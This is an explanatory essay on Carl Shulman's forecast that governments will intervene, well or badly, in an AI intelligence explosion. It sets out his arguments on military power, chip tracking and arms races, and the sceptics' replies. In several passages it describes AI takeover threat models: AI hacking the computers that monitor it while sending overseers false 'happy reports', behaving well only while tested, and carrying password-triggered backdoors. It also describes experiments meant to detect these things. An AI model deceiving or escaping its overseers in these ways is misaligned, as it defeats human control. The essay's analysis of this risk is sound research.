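# Carl Shulman's forecast that governments will intervene strongly in an intelligence explosion

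## What Shulman predicts

Carl Shulman is a Canadian researcher who has spent about twenty years studying how very capable AI would affect economies, armies and states. He expects that if governments see clear evidence of how much military and economic power AI brings, they will intervene forcefully in its development, but he warns that they may do so badly.

Shulman studied philosophy at the University of Toronto and Harvard, then law at New York University. In 2023 he was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He keeps a low profile, and much of his thinking has never been formally published, so readers have to piece the forecast together from interviews.

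Four of Shulman's interviews matter most. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel talked to him for seven or eight hours and released the conversation in two parts in June 2023. *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* is mainly about how fast AI could improve, and *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* is about the dangers and what states could do about them. A year later 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released another two-part interview. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris 2024) covers growth and conflict between states ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever people can). The second part, released in July, covers government and politics. In these interviews, Shulman never puts a number on the chance that governments will intervene.

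### The speed he has in mind

Shulman uses the term intelligence explosion for a period in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, so that each improvement comes faster than the last. This does not require AI that equals people at everything. He told Patel to watch for when AI systems add about as much to research as the human researchers do, raising their productivity by 50 or 100 per cent. His starting point in 2023 was that better methods doubled what AI software could get out of the same chips about every eight months. That much help from AI might cut the doubling time to four months. The improved systems would then help more, and the doubling time would fall to two months, then towards one.

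Shulman estimates that each doubling is 25 to 35 per cent harder to find than the last, but each also makes the AI workforce twice as effective. If AI did all the research, each doubling would therefore take roughly two-thirds as long as the one before it (1.3 divided by 2). The doubling time would fall from eight months to about five, then to a little over three, and would keep falling until researchers had found all the gains that existing chips allow.

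Shulman expects software to improve first, because a better program can run immediately on existing chips, while better chips have to be manufactured. Physical industry comes next. At first, people do the physical work while AI systems guide them through phones and headsets, and car factories switch to making robots. He estimates that the car industry, at its present scale, could make a billion human-sized robots a year. He then expects the stock of robots and factories to double in under a year, and later in months, compared with about fifteen years for the world economy now. When Wiblin and Harris asked how likely such a transition was to happen, or clearly begin, within twenty years, he said it was more likely than not.

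If AI goes from doing a small share of economic and scientific work to doing nearly all of it in two years instead of twenty, legislatures and diplomats have very little time to respond.

### What he said, and when

The table lists his main statements about governments by date. Timestamps mark the start of an answer for the two conversations with Patel and the start of a chapter for 80,000 Hours.

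| Date | Interview and timestamp | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Patel, part 1, 02:10:18 | A very large company or consortium runs the leading AI project, probably under government supervision and possibly with government money |
| June 2023 | Patel, part 2, 00:10:31 | Government must limit the race between companies |
| June 2023 | Patel, part 2, 00:13:09 | Government may well misjudge what safety requires |
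| June 2023 | Patel, part 2, 00:14:38 | Government is likelier to notice the danger than he had feared, but may still not understand it |
| June 2023 | Patel, part 2, 01:48:01 | If the size of the risk were known, government responses would be a lot better |
| June 2023 | Patel, part 2, 02:58:42 | Governments must get together, at least to stop reckless compromises on safety |
| June 2024 | Wiblin and Harris, part 1, 00:05:20 | The means of regulating AI have to exist years before anyone needs them |
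| June 2024 | Wiblin and Harris, part 1, 01:29:13 | Reasonable hope of avoiding maximum speed; doubt that anyone will restrict growth drastically |
| July 2024 | 80,000 Hours, part 2, opening and 02:03:58 | Political momentum would be much greater given clear evidence of AI's capabilities |

### How firmly he holds it

Shulman predicts that governments will notice an intelligence explosion, act forcefully, and act well. He is least sure that they will act well.

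Shulman told Patel that the prospect of officials noticing the danger was much better than he might have feared, because leading AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were sounding the alarm and officials would not face a united front of experts denying the problem. He was comparing this with a worse world he had once imagined, but did not predict that officials would see the danger in time. In the same answer, he said that government might "really fail to understand" the issue and fail to deal with it.

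Shulman's notion of clear evidence doesn't distinguish AI's power from its danger, but the power should be fairly easy to see. He predicted, with little hedging, that views like his would spread as developments in AI became clearer. Danger is harder to see, because an AI system with hostile aims has good reason to behave well while people are testing it. Shulman wants experiments that would expose such aims early, and thinks that proof of them would make rival governments more willing to cooperate and to trust each other's motives. But he also allows that the proof may not arrive, and that people sometimes collectively miss real risks. A government could therefore recognize AI's military value long before it recognizes that AI might threaten the government itself.

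Shulman's wording on forceful action is more confident, though still careful. In the scenario he imagined aloud to Patel, the consortium comes "likely with a lot of government interest and supervision, possibly with government funding". 80,000 Hours placed his remark about political momentum at the head of the July episode, but it comes from a later passage in which he explains why he would rather see a pause in AI development late than early. He was comparing the political will available at those two times, and he did not say that it would be enough.

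Shulman has doubts about whether governments will act well. When Patel asked whether a government could set the right safety standards, Shulman called that one of the major problems and said it was very plausible that the judgement would be poor. Even if the United States and its allies put all their leading companies under common rules, they might still approve very advanced AI with too little protection, because someone would argue that a rival was about to overtake them. He also says that once progress on safety has brought the apparent risk down to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, people round it to zero and go ahead.

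His estimate of the chance of AI takeover, meaning AI systems seizing control from human governments against their will, fits with this. In the 2000s he might have said 10 per cent. By June 2023 he said one in four or one in five, depending on the day. He did not exclude government action from that figure, so it presumably includes whatever good he expects governments to do. Asked why he was not gloomier, he talked about how people train and inspect AI systems, and hardly mentioned governments. He is still hopeful overall, and a year later he told 80,000 Hours that things would more likely than not turn out quite well. But he expects strong government action and still puts the chance of takeover at 20 or 25 per cent, so he does not think such action will guarantee that takeover is prevented.

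### What strong intervention could mean

Strong intervention is any state action that changes the course of AI development, and Shulman's examples point in opposite directions.

Some of the interventions Shulman predicts are safety rules. He told Patel that companies might need approval from government inspectors before training a model more than a set margin larger than earlier ones. He also said governments might require companies to spend 50 or even 90 per cent of their AI budgets on making sure that the systems do not overthrow anybody. He estimated that less than 1 per cent of effort went into such work in 2023.

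Governments that recognised a serious risk could also agree to slow an intelligence explosion, spreading its most dangerous stretch over a couple of years instead of a few months. Shulman sees competition as the only reason to go faster.

State funding, as in the consortium scenario, could go either way. Public money brings officials into the room, and it also buys speed.

If the major powers distrust one another, each may decide it must build a vast automated industry, and the army such an industry can produce, before its rivals do. Shulman thinks leaders could authorise this even knowing it was dangerous. An official who cared only about outpacing rivals might promote whichever scientists said there was nothing to worry about. In 2024 Shulman told Wiblin and Harris that a mild version of this arms race had already begun, with American export controls on advanced chips and subsidies for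 domestic chip industries in the United States and China.

All of these would count as strong intervention. The forecast would be correct whether a government signed a treaty or spent heavily on a race and waived its own safety rules. The second is what Shulman most wants to prevent.

### Forecast and advice

Much of what Shulman says about governments is advice that is easily mistaken for prediction. For example, he says that government must limit the race. He had described to Patel a situation in which several companies are within months of one another. Each can reason that if it holds back, a rival will take the same risk anyway, so it would lose the prize without making anyone safer. A government can change that calculation for all of them at once, so Shulman calls it extremely important that one does. His argument shows that intervention is needed, but governments often fail to do what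 is needed.

Shulman has also said which outcomes and policies he favors, but not which he expects. He told 80,000 Hours that the best case might be an international deal to regulate the pace of progress around the time AI fully automates AI research. Next best is a race between large blocs of countries in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend an extra six months or a year on safety. The worst might be a close race between companies, a "corporate free-for-all". He spoke warmly of the American executive order, issued in October 2023, that required developers to report on the training of powerful new models, and he was much more open to a binding agreement among all the great powers than to a voluntary pause by a few companies.

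Some of Shulman's advice is about protecting people from governments. Human soldiers can refuse to join a coup, but automated forces might not, so he wants the AI systems in armies and police forces to reject illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. He thinks changing these systems' rules should require broad support across rival parties. He also suggested holding elections more often during very rapid change. He was not optimistic about these reforms, because he said changes on that scale need a great deal of foresight and meet great inertia and resistance. His doubts fit poorly with a general expectation that governments will respond quickly, but they are consistent with governments moving fast on what affects their power and slowly on what would constrain it.

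### How much slowing he expects

Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 2024 interviews, objected that countries might agree to give up some growth for a calmer transition. He reasoned that people whose incomes had risen ten- or a hundredfold in a few years would have far more to lose, and that people care more about safety as they get richer.

Shulman told Wiblin and Harris that he had "reasonable hope" of avoiding the fastest possible growth, but doubted that growth would be wildly restricted. He argued that fixed political terms of four or five years would make little sense at full speed. It would be as though a British prime minister elected in 1800 were still in office today, with the whole Industrial Revolution packed into one term. Even someone keen on progress, he said, might prefer an economy that doubled every year to one that doubled every month. An economy that doubled every year would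 still be growing about fifteen times as quickly as today's.

Shulman sees two pressures against a slower pace. If voters knew that a little more scientific and industrial expansion would cure deadly diseases, many would demand it. The stronger pressure is military, because no great power wants to hold back while another builds an overwhelming lead. Shulman thinks a significant slowdown could follow if the great powers could agree on limits that eased that fear. But all of them would have to take part, and compliance would be hardest to check early on, when a country that is behind in AI cannot properly examine the leader's systems and the leader is reluctant to hand them over.

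Shulman gave no odds for such a slowdown, but said he was happy to argue over whether the chance was 10, 30, 70 or 90 per cent. He rejected the idea that local opposition to new housing or power stations shows that states would forgo something like a second Industrial Revolution. The delays he discusses are short. In 2023 he told Patel that taking one, two or three years instead of a few months would be a clear win if it averted a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. In 2024 he said he hoped that agreements made in advance might "slightly slow it down" and leave room for at least a little human oversight.

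## Why he expects governments to act

Shulman worked out much of his reasoning about states long before the interviews. In the 2000s, several writers wanted governments to slow AI research. Critics replied that a country that held back would only lose the work to its competitors, and some pointed to the poor record of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails.

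Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that most countries can live with one more nuclear state, because nuclear deterrence is fairly stable and the nuclear powers protect their allies. But an intelligence explosion anywhere would endanger every state, because it could end in a fatal accident or in one country's dominance. States therefore have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. They also thought that agreement would be harder to reach on AI, and that an outright ban would take strong evidence of very high risks in the near term, a condition similar to one that Shulman's forecast still depends on.

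Shulman later gave five reasons for his forecast. They support different parts of it, and only the last offers much hope that governments will act well.

### Military power

Shulman told Patel that a major power left out of explosive growth "would be helpless before another one that had undergone it". If officials come to believe this, they will have a very strong motive to take charge of AI.

An intelligence explosion could leave rivals helpless because of its speed. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong doubted that drones, for instance, would upset the balance between leading armies, because a country slightly behind could fall back on older weapons, including nuclear ones. Those weapons might not protect a country many generations behind. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies inside the American project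 and Britain had taken part in it. If an intelligence explosion packed decades of progress into a few months, a rival that started only months late could face weapons many generations ahead of its own, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely even if it had nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would want "government control over systems capable of producing an intelligence explosion".

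Shulman described to Patel what a lead in AI might do in war. He said that early in both Iraq wars, losses between American and Iraqi forces were roughly 100 to 1 in the Americans' favor, largely because American weapons were better aimed. AI could improve aim again, and it could search sensor data for the submarines and truck-mounted missiles that nuclear states hide so that no enemy can destroy them all at once. A country that found them could strike first, which would make its rival's deterrent much less effective.

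The number of machines would also matter militarily. Shulman calculated for Wiblin and Harris that 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth would supply about a million watts per person. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so that power could run 10,000 equally efficient machines for every person alive, or far more if they were insect-sized. A state with even a small part of that industry could field more drones than any existing army could match.

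All this is conjecture. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats it as an open question whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or would mainly put destructive power into more hands. But a government would probably bring in its defence ministry if it seriously feared that a rival could find its submarines, even if it wasn't sure.

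There is little historical evidence on whether that fear would lead to a race or to restraint. Scientists building the first atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their rough calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that we therefore know very little about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a global catastrophe.

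### Reactors, bombs and crops

People who expect regulation to stifle AI often point to nuclear power. Shulman agrees that governments have held nuclear power back, and thinks they were wrong to. He told Wiblin and Harris that it kills far fewer people than fossil fuels, yet safety rules made it too expensive in most places, and Germany and Japan turned against it after the Fukushima accident. Judging by France, other countries gave up somewhat cheaper electricity and cleaner air.

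A country that forgoes civilian nuclear reactors suffers real losses, but its government does not fall because of them. Shulman argues that no country lost the Cold War because it had too few civilian reactors. Nuclear weapons had no close substitute, and every great power either built them or relied on an ally that had them. He thinks AI would create much of the same military demand, along with economic gains far larger than reactors could have offered. He groups genetically modified (GM) crops with reactors, since a state that refuses them gives up something useful but does not endanger itself.

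Shulman also draws on the idea of a regulatory haven, a country that attracts an activity by permitting what others restrict. His example is the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by offering business a favourable place to operate. If the United States refused the construction that a robot economy needs, giving up incomes of a million dollars or more per person, the UAE could allow it and multiply its own income a hundredfold. The new industry could then spread to the UAE's trading partners, to the oceans and eventually into space. A haven for nuclear power could not expand in this way, because France cannot supply the whole world with electricity, and a single country that welcomed GM crops could not capture most of their worldwide benefit.

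If this is right, states will be heavily involved whether they want the growth or want to limit it. To get the growth, a government has to clear land, rewrite its rules and protect what it has attracted. Limiting it would also mean persuading or coercing every other country that might host it. A lasting ban therefore looks unlikely, because a single holdout could break it and would gain enormously by doing so.

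Small havens are limited by their dependence on larger countries. The UAE can offer land and permits, but it does not make advanced chips and could not easily defy the great powers if they acted together. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an essay that cites Shulman's 2009 paper, considers AI developers fleeing to a "safe haven" and suggests that other countries might prevent it. Washington and Beijing could probably close a haven if they agreed on limits, so havens would matter most if the great powers were already divided. In that case, the limits would fail even without a haven.

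### Chips that governments can find

A government that wants to control AI also needs something it can inspect or shut down. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong were pessimistic about this. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialised plants, whereas AI research seemed to need only skilled people and computers. Verifying a treaty would have required extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers across whole countries. Sanctions might not work either, because a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might soon be strong enough to ignore them.

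By 2023 the leading AI systems depended on vast numbers of specialised chips, and very few companies could make them. Nvidia designs many of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies the machines that print their circuits. When Patel asked whether this long supply chain would help people stop a hostile AI, Shulman said its main value is that it gives governments a chance to regulate "before this whole nightmarish process could get in motion".

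The data centres are also large enough to identify. Shulman imagined a model whose parameters take up 80 terabytes, at a time when a leading chip had about 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Storing the model in memory would take about a thousand chips. This advantage for governments shrinks with time, because developers can fit much of a large model's ability into a smaller one, and their methods would improve very quickly during an intelligence explosion.

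Shulman insists that the means of regulation must exist years before anyone needs them. This makes most sense for hardware tracking, which means keeping records and making checks so that governments know where advanced chips are. If officials started only once an intelligence explosion was under way, they might have only months to trace millions of chips that companies had already sold, resold or moved abroad.

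Others have since built plans around the same idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing used to train AI and check compliance by tracking chips. Rodriguez and Cox, presenting a pause proposal called Plan A for 80,000 Hours, list chip tracking among the steps to pursue now. They also want engineers to start building devices that would let one side verify what the other's computers are doing.

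Shulman distinguishes between governments' ability to control AI and their willingness to do so. In a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), an essay arguing that people could choose not to create AGI, he wrote that the American and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies from building AI that might overthrow the government, provided they believe in the danger and make it a priority. He added that restraining those companies while a foreign rival carries on would take much more conviction. He thought an international deal to delay the most advanced AI was possible, but also that it was very plausible there would be none.

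### Dangers brought forward

Governments are bad at dealing with dangers that are decades away. Shulman thinks an intelligence explosion would partly solve this problem by making those dangers immediate.

He illustrated the point for Patel with AI minds that think a thousand times as fast as people. A society of such minds would live through a thousand years of its own history in one calendar year, so a war that breaks out once in a thousand of those years could be expected within one calendar year. Leaders who would put off a treaty to prevent a war that might come in 50 or 100 years have much more reason to sign one if the war might come before the next election.

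This is mainly a reason to expect governments to take notice. Dangerous inventions that might otherwise have appeared one at a time over centuries could arrive together, so officials would care more about each one but have less time to understand it. They would also take notice in time only if somebody in government believed the dangers were coming that soon.

### What officials will know

In 2023 the three scientists who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for founding deep learning disagreed about the danger of AI. Hinton, whose warnings had encouraged Shulman, had left Google to speak freely. Yoshua Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, while Yann LeCun dismissed the risk. Shulman also mentioned to Wiblin a second open letter, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war and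 pandemics. Such warnings may get officials' attention even though they do not show which scientists are right.

Shulman puts more hope in experiments. Nobody can safely give an AI system a real chance to seize power to see what it does, so he suggests smaller tests, such as one in which a system can take over the signal that rewards it. He also described to Patel a computer cut off from the internet, on which an AI has to break through the security and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, the researchers know that their defences failed, even if they don't know how. They could also test lie detectors for AI by training a system to claim that the sky is green and seeing whether it learns to fool the detector. If it does, regulators would have a concrete reason to hold development back.

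Such proof could help rivals cooperate because neither would have to rely on the other's promises. If American and Chinese officials both had strong evidence that an advanced model would overthrow their governments, each side could infer that the other had the same reason to be cautious. Patel compared this with the theory that wars are most likely when one side thinks the other is bluffing.

Other kinds of knowledge can make a race more dangerous, as Shulman helped to show in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper written with Armstrong and Bostrom. It models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The model also includes enmity, measured from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is just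 as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to succeed itself. At 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as disaster.

When two teams know each other's skill and the leader is too careful, the other team will cut its own safety and overtake. The leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety can reach 0.4. If the lead falls to 0.05, safety falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 per cent. Learning that a rival is close behind can lead a team to take greater risks.

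The model assumes that every team already understands the danger, whereas Shulman's experiments are meant to provide that understanding. The two results are therefore compatible, but a government may well learn how close its rival is before it learns how dangerous the technology is.

Shulman cites climate change as a case in which evidence did move governments. Scientists studied it for decades and slowly reached a firm consensus, and governments did more as the consensus grew. He admits that they did less than they should have, especially in developing clean energy, and that a large political movement in the United States still resisted the science. So climate change supports a modest claim, that overwhelming evidence eventually gets most people to accept a problem and some governments to act on it. That took decades, and an intelligence explosion might allow only months. Evidence about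 AI might also be less reliable, because an AI system could have a motive to behave well while researchers are testing it.

### Others who expect governments to act

Several other writers have reached similar conclusions, not always independently. Stefan Schubert, a Swedish philosopher, started from the poor record of past predictions of disaster. In a 2016 essay, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, he argued that forecasters often picture people walking blindly into a catastrophe and forget that they will try to prevent it. One of his examples was Marx, who did not expect the ruling classes to do what was needed to prevent revolution. Schubert's argument does not depend on military competition, so it gives Shulman some separate support. But it is very general, people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, and many of the catastrophes they avoided gave them years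 of warning.

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, took President Biden's executive order on AI as one sign that governments would treat the risk seriously, and expected concern to grow as AI became more capable. He therefore thought people worried about AI should spend less effort on getting governments to respond and more on making the response a good one. Shulman, similarly, is less sure that governments will respond well than that they will respond.

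Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), he and his co-founders argued that societies give up technologies that have good substitutes, but not those that offer something unique, such as nuclear weapons. Their distinction is nearly the same as Shulman's contrast between reactors and bombs, and they use it to argue that nobody can stop full automation.

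In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the boldest prediction, that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined companies working for the state much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, in a joint effort to keep ahead of China, and did not expect outright nationalisation. This resembles the supervised consortium Shulman had described a year earlier, but Aschenbrenner gave a date and was far more confident. He also thanked Shulman, among others, for conversations that shaped his thinking, so his agreement is weaker evidence than an independent forecast would be.

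The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay has the same limitation, since it draws on Shulman's early work. It argues that unless the military is very naive, it would at some point confiscate a private project that had powerful AI. The essay also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expected that governments would "out-resource any private company" once they became serious about superhuman AI. It allows for one important exception, an intelligence explosion that is over before any government knows it has begun.

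## Why sceptics doubt it

Shulman's forecast depends on governments getting clear evidence, and some people who fear AI more than he does think they never will. Others expect officials to understand what is happening but respond too slowly or clumsily, or make things worse. Shulman concedes much of what both groups say.

### Smoke but no alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that no event will ever settle how close dangerous AI is. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When students sat in groups of three, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but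 only 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. People in a group try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky thinks any warning signs from AI are "always going to be arguable". When a computer wins at chess or Go, experts can say that the game was easier than it looked. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran one. Governments are usually outside the leading project, so they know less than the people inside it. MIRI's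 *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's warning that people who wait will, in the average case, "not act at all until after it's essentially over".

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in March 2023 in TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wrote that the key thresholds on the way to smarter-than-human AI may not be obvious, and that a six-month pause would not be enough.

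His 2017 essay addressed researchers who wanted to put off safety work until AGI was near. It applies less well to a defence ministry, which may act on a suspicion that a rival is ahead without waiting for experts to agree. So the argument gives more reason to doubt that governments will recognise AI's danger than to doubt that they will recognise its power.

Shulman conceded to Patel that people might lose control early and without noticing, when AI systems break into the computers that train and monitor them. The overseers would still receive "happy reports" and would keep building data centres and robots for systems that were already hostile. The AI would have good reason to hide its hostility at that stage, because large data centres are easy to find and destroy.

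He also thinks an AI plot would be extremely hard to hide. Training repeatedly changes an AI system to make it produce whatever its examiners rate most highly, and they would rate evidence of a plot very highly. A spy in the Manhattan Project could do good work and keep his loyalties to himself, because nobody rewired his brain each time he helped. Shulman says no human conspiracy has ever faced that much pressure to expose itself. But this protection works only while people still control the computers, so governments would have to look for hostile motives before they had any obvious reason to.

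### A year to pass a law

If a legislature took twelve months to pass a law on AI, AI software would become about 2.8 times as efficient in that time, assuming the eight-month doubling time that Shulman started from in 2023. It would become 64 times as efficient if the doubling time were two months, and 4,096 times if it were one month. In the two-month case, a law requiring inspections above a certain amount of computing could miss systems that did the same work with one sixty-fourth of that amount.

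Shulman's estimates imply that if AI did all the research during an intelligence explosion, each doubling would take about two-thirds as long as the last. If doublings took five months when a legislature began its work, about four would occur in roughly a year, a sixteenfold gain. That pace might not last the whole year, but legislators would still be voting on a technology quite different from the one they had debated.

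Shulman makes the same point when he compares an intelligence explosion to an Industrial Revolution that happens within a single election cycle, and he offers no complete answer to it. He wants governments to build the means of regulation years ahead, and to slow the most dangerous stretch so that institutions can keep up. He also told Wiblin and Harris that AI could speed up government itself by giving politicians unlimited cheap lawyers, bureaucrats and advisers. That would help with drafting and paperwork, but less with disagreement within a parliament or distrust between governments.

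Shulman cites the growth of American military industry in the Second World War as a precedent for rapid industrial expansion. It is also a precedent for rapid government action, but the government was expanding production for a war. The example is therefore better evidence that a state could quickly accelerate AI than that it could restrain it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems gradually taking over research at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The White House grasps the full significance only in the summer of 2027, when the intelligence explosion is well under way. That October a leaked memo reveals that the company's newest system may be working against its makers, and officials join a committee to oversee the system. China is only months behind. In one ending the committee keeps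 racing and AI later kills almost everyone, while in the other the committee slows down and people stay in control.

The government intervenes in both of the story's endings, which shows how little Shulman's forecast rules out. The story is not evidence that events will go this way.

### Covid-19 as a rehearsal

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, drew lessons for AI from Covid-19 in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). People who expect AI to advance gradually hope that institutions will learn from smaller problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger is serious. Krakovna pointed out that the pandemic had offered all three opportunities and most institutions had wasted them. She concluded that, unless institutions improve, nobody should expect even gradual AI progress to go well by default.

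Shulman himself was just as critical of the response to Covid-19 in his July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers had long named coronaviruses as a likely source of the next pandemic, and the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS had already caused outbreaks. He put the damage from Covid-19 at more than $10 trillion and said it would have been worth spending $100 billion a year to prevent it. When the virus reached the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own test and stopped others from using theirs, so officials could not see where the disease was spreading.

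Governments handled vaccines better, but Shulman thinks they still spent far too little on them. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid to mass-produce vaccines before their trials had finished, was large by historical standards, but he thinks an extra sum at least ten times as large would have been justified to end lockdowns even slightly sooner. European governments haggled over prices and, by his reckoning, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved.

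He attributes much of this to politicians and officials trying to avoid blame. A politician who buys a vaccine that fails will be embarrassed, but one who buys too little can usually avoid responsibility for the deaths that follow. A local official who reports a new disease may start a panic and lose his job.

Shulman had applied similar reasoning to larger catastrophes in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours about the common-sense case for preventing them. American agencies will spend up to about $4 million to save one life, which makes the lives of all Americans worth about $1,300 trillion. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If that is right, cutting the risk by a hundredth would be worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States alone. Governments could therefore justify spending heavily on prevention without considering distant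 generations, but they neglect it even by the standards they apply to road safety.

Covid-19 is still partly evidence for Shulman's forecast. Governments that had spent little on prevention closed schools, borders and whole industries within weeks once hospitals began to fill. If they respond to AI the same way, they will intervene forcefully but late. That would be a poor way to handle an AI takeover, which people might not be able to reverse.

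#### Would AI advisers arrive in time?

Shulman's main hope for better decisions is advice from AI systems that people have good reason to trust. In his retelling of the pandemic, these systems warn China's leaders early on how badly an uncontrolled outbreak would damage the party. A local official can report the disease without fear because he is following advice that his superiors also trust. An American president learns which committee is holding up the vaccine and that blocked tests will hurt his chances of re-election. Politicians can cite the advice when they do something controversial, and they look worse if they ignore it and things go wrong.

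Wiblin objected that politics is about power as well as knowledge, and that many people would refuse to believe an AI however good its record. Shulman answered that AI advice could do a lot of good before most people accepted it. Leaders already want policies that work, and they could have their own allies build or check the AI advisers. If even 5 per cent of voters switched parties because of honest AI advice, politicians would have to pay attention.

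The timing is much harder to predict, and Shulman himself told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows how good AI advisers will be when governments face their first big decisions about AI. He also asked why anyone should trust ChatGPT if it recommended rules that suited OpenAI. Developers or intruders can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret password, and in 2024 he thought it very difficult to rule this out. The problem is worst between rival countries, because the one that is behind cannot properly check the leader's system.

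As a partial solution, Shulman suggests that a government could use a weaker model it trusts to cross-examine a stronger one it doesn't, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. He also thinks governments have a selfish reason to pay for better checks, because no army wants weapons that a supplier could control with a code word.

An adviser's forecasts about the whole economy are also hard to test. A developer can test predictions about millions of separate workers, but there is only one world economy and one history to learn from. An adviser could therefore have an excellent record on ordinary questions and still have little evidence of good judgement about an intelligence explosion, which has never happened. Good advisers might well help governments manage the later stages, but officials will probably have to make the first decisions through institutions much like those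 that handled Covid-19.

### Awake and racing

Some people accept that governments will act and are alarmed by the prospect. *The AGI Awakeness valley of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses what might follow if the American government "wakes up" to AGI. A government that saw a chance to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals might race instead of slowing down.

Shulman shares this fear. He told Patel that people in rival countries already argue that their own country must not be left behind. A country with a lead of a year or two can put off building robot armies that might one day overthrow it. As the others catch up, each government becomes more willing to take the risk. Even without a formal army, hostile AI could turn factories and robots against people if AI is running them.

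The military argument is among Shulman's best reasons for expecting governments to act, but officials' belief in it is also the main threat to a good outcome. The more firmly they believe that a country left out of explosive growth would be helpless, the more likely they are to take charge and the less willing they will be to slow down afterwards.

However, racing is not always the sensible choice for rivals. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, showed this with a simple game in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. But if either builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which each player loses 10.

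If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and your rival holds back, building loses you 1 unit on average, so holding back is better. If your rival builds, you lose 6 units on average by building and 10 by holding back, so building is better. Each side therefore does best by copying the other, and both are better off if neither builds. With Grace's numbers, building is the better choice whatever your rival does when the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and the worse choice whatever your rival does when it is above 90 per cent.

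Those thresholds come from made-up costs. If disaster costs 100 units instead of 10, which still understates the harm, racing is the better choice regardless of what the rival does only when the risk is below about 8 per cent. Governments' choices therefore depend heavily on how likely they think disaster is and how much weight they give it. A government convinced of AI's military value but not of its danger would see a plain arms race. Shulman puts so much weight on experiments that might reveal hostile AI because they could change officials' minds about whether they are in such a race. Even then, each side would need some assurance that the other was holding back.

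### When to pause

If governments will be readier to act later, people who want a pause could wait for them. Shulman largely favours waiting. When 80,000 Hours asked him why he had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, he said the important question is what happens during the pause. Extra months help most when AI is improving fastest and can threaten its overseers. Having six months instead of two to check a system that might hack its own servers could make an enormous difference, while six months in 2023 would have helped much less.

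He also thought an early pause could do harm. The least worried companies would gain ground if only the most worried ones stopped, and rivals would catch up if only the United States stopped, leaving less time to spare at the end. The letter covered the training of large models but not the building of chip factories and data centres, so other countries could have used the time to prepare. Shulman compares this with nuclear disarmament. He supports treaties to shrink arsenals, but he would oppose NATO scrapping all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

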